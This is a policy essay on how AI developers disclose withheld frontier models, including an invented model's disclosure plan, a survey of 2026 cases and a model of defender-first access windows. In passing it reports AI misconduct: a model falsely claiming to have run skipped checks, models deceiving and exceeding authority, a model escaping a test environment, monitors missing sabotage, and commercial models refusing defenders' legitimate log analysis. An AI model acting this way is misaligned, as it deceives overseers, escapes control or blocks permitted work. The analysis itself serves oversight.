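A reader commented on the Transformer article that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked for practical ways to share information safely. Developers have several options, which they can combine.

Developers can tell officials before the public, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes. But the paper found that no agency was clearly responsible for some newer dangers, such as deceptive models, so a warning might reach nobody with a duty to act.

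A promise to tell officials can also be too weak to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which the company "aim[s] to share" information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The reviewers gave this part of the policy 50 per cent, criticising vague words such as "may" and "aim to". A company that trusts its own safeguards could also conclude that a risk is not "unmitigated" and that it has nothing to report.

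Developers can disclose how dangerous a capability is without revealing how to reproduce it, by publishing a rating such as OpenAI's "Critical" or a score alongside that of a public model. The comparison with a public model is usually more informative than a rating alone, because several models of different strength can share the top rating. Charnock and colleagues suggest the same approach for computing power. For instance, a company could publish that its internal use had doubled since the last report, without giving the number of chips.

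A developer can also delay publication. This works best with a fixed date, as in Google Project Zero's 90-day rule for software flaws, because outsiders can hold the developer to it. If the developer promises only to publish "when it is safe", it alone decides when the delay ends. It can also publish a hash of the delayed document immediately, so that outsiders can later check that the document hasn't been changed.

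Finally, an outsider can review what the developer has removed. Anthropic invited reviewers of its April 2026 risk update to comment on the redactions. Such a reviewer should say publicly whether seeing the missing text would change a reader's conclusion about the risk. A yes or no is enough, and it reveals no secrets. Delaney and colleagues go further for regulators, arguing that a developer generally should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the proper legal authority just because the information is confidential.

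### A disclosure for an invented model

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, and 600 employees start using it on 2 March to write code and generate training data. In tests, Heron takes control of 14 of 20 simulated water-treatment networks, partly by exploiting unknown flaws in two brands of industrial controller. The company's best public model takes control of 2. The company decides not to release Heron.

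By 16 March, 14 days after internal use began, the company sends its regulator a full report and tells the two manufacturers about the flaws. On 30 March it publishes a short notice advising water companies to take control systems off the public internet and restrict remote logins, which they can do without knowing what the flaws are. The company divides the information as follows.

| Information | Who gets it | Reason |
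|---|---|---|
| Heron exists, and staff have used it since 2 March | Public | Outsiders can ask questions early, and rivals learn little they can copy |
| It took over 14 of 20 simulated networks, which had no active defenders, against 2 of 20 for the best public model | Public | Water companies can judge the urgency, and the scores reveal no method |
| The controllers' brands and flaws | Regulator and manufacturers now; public after a fix, or on 14 June at the latest | Attackers could use the flaws before a fix |
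| Prompts and full records of the attacks | Regulator and an outside evaluator only | They can check the scores, but criminals could repeat the attacks |
| The company is withholding Heron because of possible attacks on water systems, not because of running costs | Public | Outsiders can tell a safety decision from a sales plan |
| 600 employees and one outside evaluator have access | Public | Outsiders can see how few people control the model |
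| Names of the employees who can reach the weights | Private | Thieves could target them, and the regulator needs only their number and the vetting rules |
| Vetting rules and controls on access to the weights | Regulator only | A disloyal employee could use the details to evade them |
| Heron writes code and training data, and experts review 90 per cent of 3,000 weekly changes to the training systems | Public | Customers can see that future products may depend on Heron |
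| In 3 of 500 long tasks, Heron claimed to have run a check that it had skipped | Public, with one example | Outsiders learn about a fault, and attackers gain nothing useful |
| Monitoring misses one in eight staged attempts at sabotage | Regulator now; public after an improvement, or on 14 June at the latest | Attackers could exploit the weakness |
| Training method and computing budget | Private | Rivals would benefit most, and defenders do not need it |
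| The company will reconsider on 1 September, and will release Heron only if outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Public | Outsiders can later check whether the company kept its word |

The evaluator reads the full report and adds a signed paragraph to the notice, confirming the scores and stating whether the omitted material would make Heron look more dangerous. Without that paragraph, the notice would be as weak as any other unchecked claim.

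Some of these choices are debatable, including whether to publish the scores. A rival would learn from them that a model can attack industrial systems, and might train its own model to do the same. The developer could instead say only that the model is "much better than our public models", but a water utility deciding whether to pay for emergency work would then have little idea how worried to be. Publishing the scores is probably worth the risk here, because they don't reveal the method to rivals and they let operators act at once.

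The monitoring's failure rate is the most difficult item. If the company mentions its monitoring but omits the failure rate, readers may assume the system works better than it does. If it publishes the rate, it tells a disloyal employee that a sabotage attempt has a fair chance of going unnoticed. It could instead write that the monitoring misses some staged attempts, that the regulator has the exact figure, and that the public will get it by 14 June. If the monitoring still misses one attempt in eight then, the company would have to publish a weakness it hasn't fixed or openly ask for more time.

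## Whether announcing a withheld model has become industry practice

Developers announced some withheld models themselves, while others became known through a leak, a launch or the press.

| Model | How the public first learned of it | Time since internal use began | Stated reason | Who had access | What outsiders could check | How long withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Announcement | Unknown | Fake text and spam | Staff, later four research partners | Smaller versions, chosen samples | 264 days |
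| First Claude (2022) | Essay as the delay ended | Unknown | Safety research first | Unknown | Nothing | About 9 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 (2022) | Rumours and Altman's remarks | Unknown | Safety work | Staff and over 50 experts | Nothing until launch | About 7 months |
| Voice Engine (2022) | Announcement | Unknown | Imitation of real people's voices | A few partners | Samples | Voice cloning still restricted a year after the announcement |
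| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Leak | 30 days | Hacking ability | Staff, then about 50 and later 200 organisations | Patched flaws, AISI's tests | Never released; similar model on sale 63 days after the announcement |
| Model 2 (2026) | Risk Report | Unknown | Exploratory model | Staff | Nothing beyond Anthropic's scores | No release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Mathematical results, then a warning | Unknown | Hacking ability | Staff and outside testers | Proofs | 27 days from the warning |
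| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Press interview | Unknown | Deception, exceeding its authority | Unknown | Nothing | Release cancelled |
| OpenAI's mathematics model (2026) | Published results | Unknown | None | Unknown | Proofs | Still unreleased on 24 November |

Mythos Preview is the only one of these models for which outsiders know when internal use began. For some of the others, they know roughly when the developer had a finished model, which limits how long it could have used the model without disclosing it. OpenAI had Voice Engine for 15 to 18 months before announcing it, about twice as long as it had GPT-4 before launch. The labels "announced" and "quietly delayed" therefore fit periods in a model's history better than the model as a whole. Anthropic quietly delayed Mythos Preview at first, then announced it after the leak.

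The two groups can't be told apart by how long developers withheld their models, but they differ partly in why. OpenAI and Anthropic made their fullest announcements when they feared that outsiders would misuse a model to fake text, clone voices or break into computers. Other people can prepare for those dangers more easily than for an AI race, which Anthropic feared in 2022. In both groups, outsiders could check very little while a model was withheld.

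The table includes only models that became known, so it cannot show how common announcements are. If a company trained five strong models, announced one and kept the other four secret, those four would be missing from the table. Some models become known by accident. Commey notes that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in identified an internal research model, IM1, as the main driver. The public might never have heard of IM1 if it had stayed inside its test.

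### Three tests for a precedent

A well-known announcement has set a precedent if other developers copy it, if they cite it as a reason for their own decisions, and if a developer that departs from it faces negative consequences. Copying alone is weak evidence, because two companies that face the same danger may independently respond alike. Citation shows influence, and consequences for departing show that the practice might survive when it becomes inconvenient.

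For a while, other developers copied OpenAI's decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2. Hugging Face and Grover's developers did the same with their larger models in 2019. There is also some evidence that developers treated GPT-2 as a precedent. AI21 Labs justified the size of its release by pointing to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover, and Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 after a researcher persuaded him that the field needed to get used to delays. Commey still calls GPT-2's staged rollout "the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument", but a scholar's citation doesn't show that developers feel bound by it.

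OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2 did not set a binding precedent, even for OpenAI. Other researchers criticised the company for withholding the model and for the publicity. Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a stronger model without a comparable announcement, and both went on to sell successful products.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI after April 2026

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that by November 2026, American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months. OpenAI warned about Astra before releasing it and kept the strongest hacking functions for approved users. It need not have imitated Anthropic in restricting access, because its own framework already ranked hacking ability and it had rated a model High in February, before the public knew about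 Mythos Preview. The July break-in gave it another reason for caution. These facts explain the early public warning less well, though OpenAI had its own earlier examples in GPT-2 and Voice Engine.

Google came closest to repeating Anthropic's arrangement of announcing a model while restricting access to it, whether or not it had Anthropic in mind. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google announced the model on 30 September and gave first access to cybersecurity partners it had vetted through its Fairwind programme. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, said the approach would give the company more confidence and put the model "in the hands of defenders as soon as possible". Anthropic had made the same argument for Project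 Glasswing.

Commercial reasons could also explain the announcement. Google published Argon's prices at the outset and named the paying customers who would get it next, as companies do when they launch a product. Voice of Sikkim relays a Bloomberg report that some people at Google worried the model might not match its rivals. An early announcement can stop customers from leaving while a company finishes its work. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government review of models before release.

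Google had talked about unreleased models before without citing safety as a reason for not releasing them. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google promoted Gemini 4 in July as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Gemini 3.5 Pro had by then missed its June launch and was still being tested with partners, and Google promised to launch it "as soon as it's ready". The public knew that both models existed but not what dangers, if any, they posed.

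*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google would widen access to Argon once it was convinced the model was robust enough. This took two weeks, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The public had waited 63 days for a similar model after the Mythos Preview announcement, and 27 days after the warning about Astra. Restricted access may be becoming a short, routine stage of a launch, though three cases are too few to establish a trend. The public learns much less from an announcement at that stage than from one about a model with no release date.

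Meta withheld its Muse AI without announcing the delay at the time. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The full post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in English, contains no dates, test results or description of the danger. Zuckerberg presented the delay as routine work and added that Meta had not asked its competitors to do the same before delaying Muse.

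Muse may not have been a withheld model. ETV Bharat calls it one, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, which could be a product built on an already available model. Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons for caution. He argued that customers would reject agents that did not do what they asked, and that companies faced heavy liability if their models caused harm. These are reasons to delay a bad product, but they don't require a company to disclose the delay.

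There is little evidence about xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, supported Amodei's call in September for slower development, but that does not show whether xAI has withheld a model. The company has a poor record on ordinary transparency, so there is little reason to expect that it would announce one.

### The Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers disclosed little at first. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for these risks internally and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the results of such tests. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent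 of the models, or about 31.

In the second half of 2026, four companies withheld something from a release. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export restrictions that would cover AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been preparing for them. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the proposal was not yet in force in November.

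| Developer and model | What it held back | When | Whether the draft rules could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | The weights, until it had reviewed security and alerted organisations to flaws | August | Unlikely, since the draft came two months later |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking data from the model's training | October | Only if the company expected them |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Some hacking functions | Early November | Possibly |
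| Alibaba, latest Qwen | The weights | By mid-November | Possibly, though charging for access is another motive |

None of these is a clear case of a withheld model. If any customer can use Qwen on Alibaba's servers, the model is generally available and the company is withholding only the weights. Still, the weights matter more here than for an American company that never publishes them, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

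Moonshot disclosed the most. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without the curbs scored 90.5 per cent. Moonshot therefore chose not to release a model that was better at hacking, and told the public its score and the reason. This is a small example of announcing a withheld model, though nobody has independently verified the scores. Moonshot announced the curbs about a week after the draft rules appeared, but the work must have begun earlier, because a week is hardly enough time to filter the data and train a model of about three trillion parameters.

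DeepSeek published a policy in December without withholding a particular model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) calls it a risk-management framework for future releases. Inc. Russia explains its three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open models in that area, and DeepSeek can publish their weights after standard checks.
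- L2 models match or beat the strongest open models but not the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek may delay their weights, publish a different model or limit some abilities unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

Because the levels are relative, a model can move from L3 to L2 when a competitor releases something stronger. AI21 Labs' 2019 rule had the same weakness. The levels also depend on what other companies disclose. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models secret, DeepSeek cannot tell where the closed frontier is and may assign a model too high a level. The policy requires only an internally documented safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders may never see the evidence for releasing it.

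### Whether Mythos Preview set a precedent

Other companies have partly copied Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Several now restrict their models' hacking abilities or give defenders first access, and Google and OpenAI announced that they were doing so. Companies have copied it less for models they do not intend to sell. Anthropic itself disclosed far less about Model 2 than it had about Mythos Preview four months earlier.

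The evidence from citations is weaker. Doshi used Anthropic's reasoning in her published remark without crediting Anthropic. Moonshot cited its own aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. DeepSeek came closest to citing a shared norm, basing its limits partly on an emerging international discussion, which is broader than one company's decision. Developers also had new security reasons of their own. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at AISI.

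There is little sign that developers suffer for departing from the practice. Zuckerberg described Meta's silent delay as something to be proud of. The American state laws do not penalise a company merely for keeping quiet about a model that only its staff use. China's draft might even give developers a reason to stay silent, because it could restrict the overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading", and announcing a breakthrough makes it easier for officials to reach that judgement. Mills found employees debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and a habit of announcing models shortly before launch would not cover these.

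### Ordinary transparency

Announcements of withheld models became more detailed in 2026, but companies had been disclosing less about the models they already sold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

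Scores fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14 with the image developer Midjourney. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But most previously scored companies also declined. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

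IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose far more than most do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being highly transparent. The same incentive may apply to withheld models, and a company might publish only enough to avoid looking worse than its competitors. The index would not show this, because a company could describe its flagship product thoroughly while keeping a stronger model secret.

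In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI reviewed public reporting by 13 organisations and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading organisations and limited among the rest.

### Whom withholding delays

Even if every developer copied the restrictions on Mythos Preview, the public would be safer only if the restrictions delayed attackers more than defenders. Commey models this using the time each group needs to obtain a comparable model. A group might steal one, build one, train one on a rival model's answers or wait for another company to release one.

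In his main example, skilled attackers obtain a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. He assumes the chance of success stays constant over time. After a year of withholding, about 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it for that year hinders defenders more.

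The result is different for unskilled criminals, who have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so withholding delays them for nearly the whole period. It also changes if attackers can do much more with the model than defenders can. Withholding therefore works best against many unskilled attackers when skilled ones have few alternatives. It works badly against an intelligence service that already has a similar model, because the service loses nothing while defenders such as a small hospital don't get the model.

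Project Glasswing and Fairwind are what Commey calls defender-first windows, in which chosen defenders get a model before everyone else. A window gives them a head start only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of success as μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish first if they have unlimited time, and the second factor lowers that chance when the window is short.

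With Commey's main assumptions, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95. Applying the formula to windows of different lengths gives these results:

| Length of window | Chance that a defender is ready in time |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, as with Argon | 9 per cent |
| 63 days, from the Mythos Preview announcement to Fable 5 | 33 per cent |
| One year | 70 per cent |

These are illustrations, because Commey chose the rates instead of measuring them. They may also be too pessimistic about Mythos Preview, since some partners had it before the announcement and Fable 5's filters kept restricting attackers after the release. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

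Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, permanent restriction in 18.3 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he narrowed or widened the ranges of his assumptions, the share for permanent restriction varied from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent.

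Evidence on the speeds is scarce. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker could therefore get a substitute for a withheld model fairly soon, which makes the restraint of Moonshot and other open-weight developers especially important. However, some organisations that can download a model lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to have.

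Restrictions have already slowed at least one defender. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. The safeguards on commercial products did not stop the attacker, OpenAI's IM1, which was running with reduced safeguards.

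Commey also points out that restricted access protects a developer's subscription income and control over its customers even if it gives defenders no head start. A company may therefore restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires. To show whether a restriction helped defenders, he recommends recording when the company announces the model, when defenders deploy protection, and when the company opens access. Without a total for the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed, outsiders cannot calculate how much protection the head start produced.
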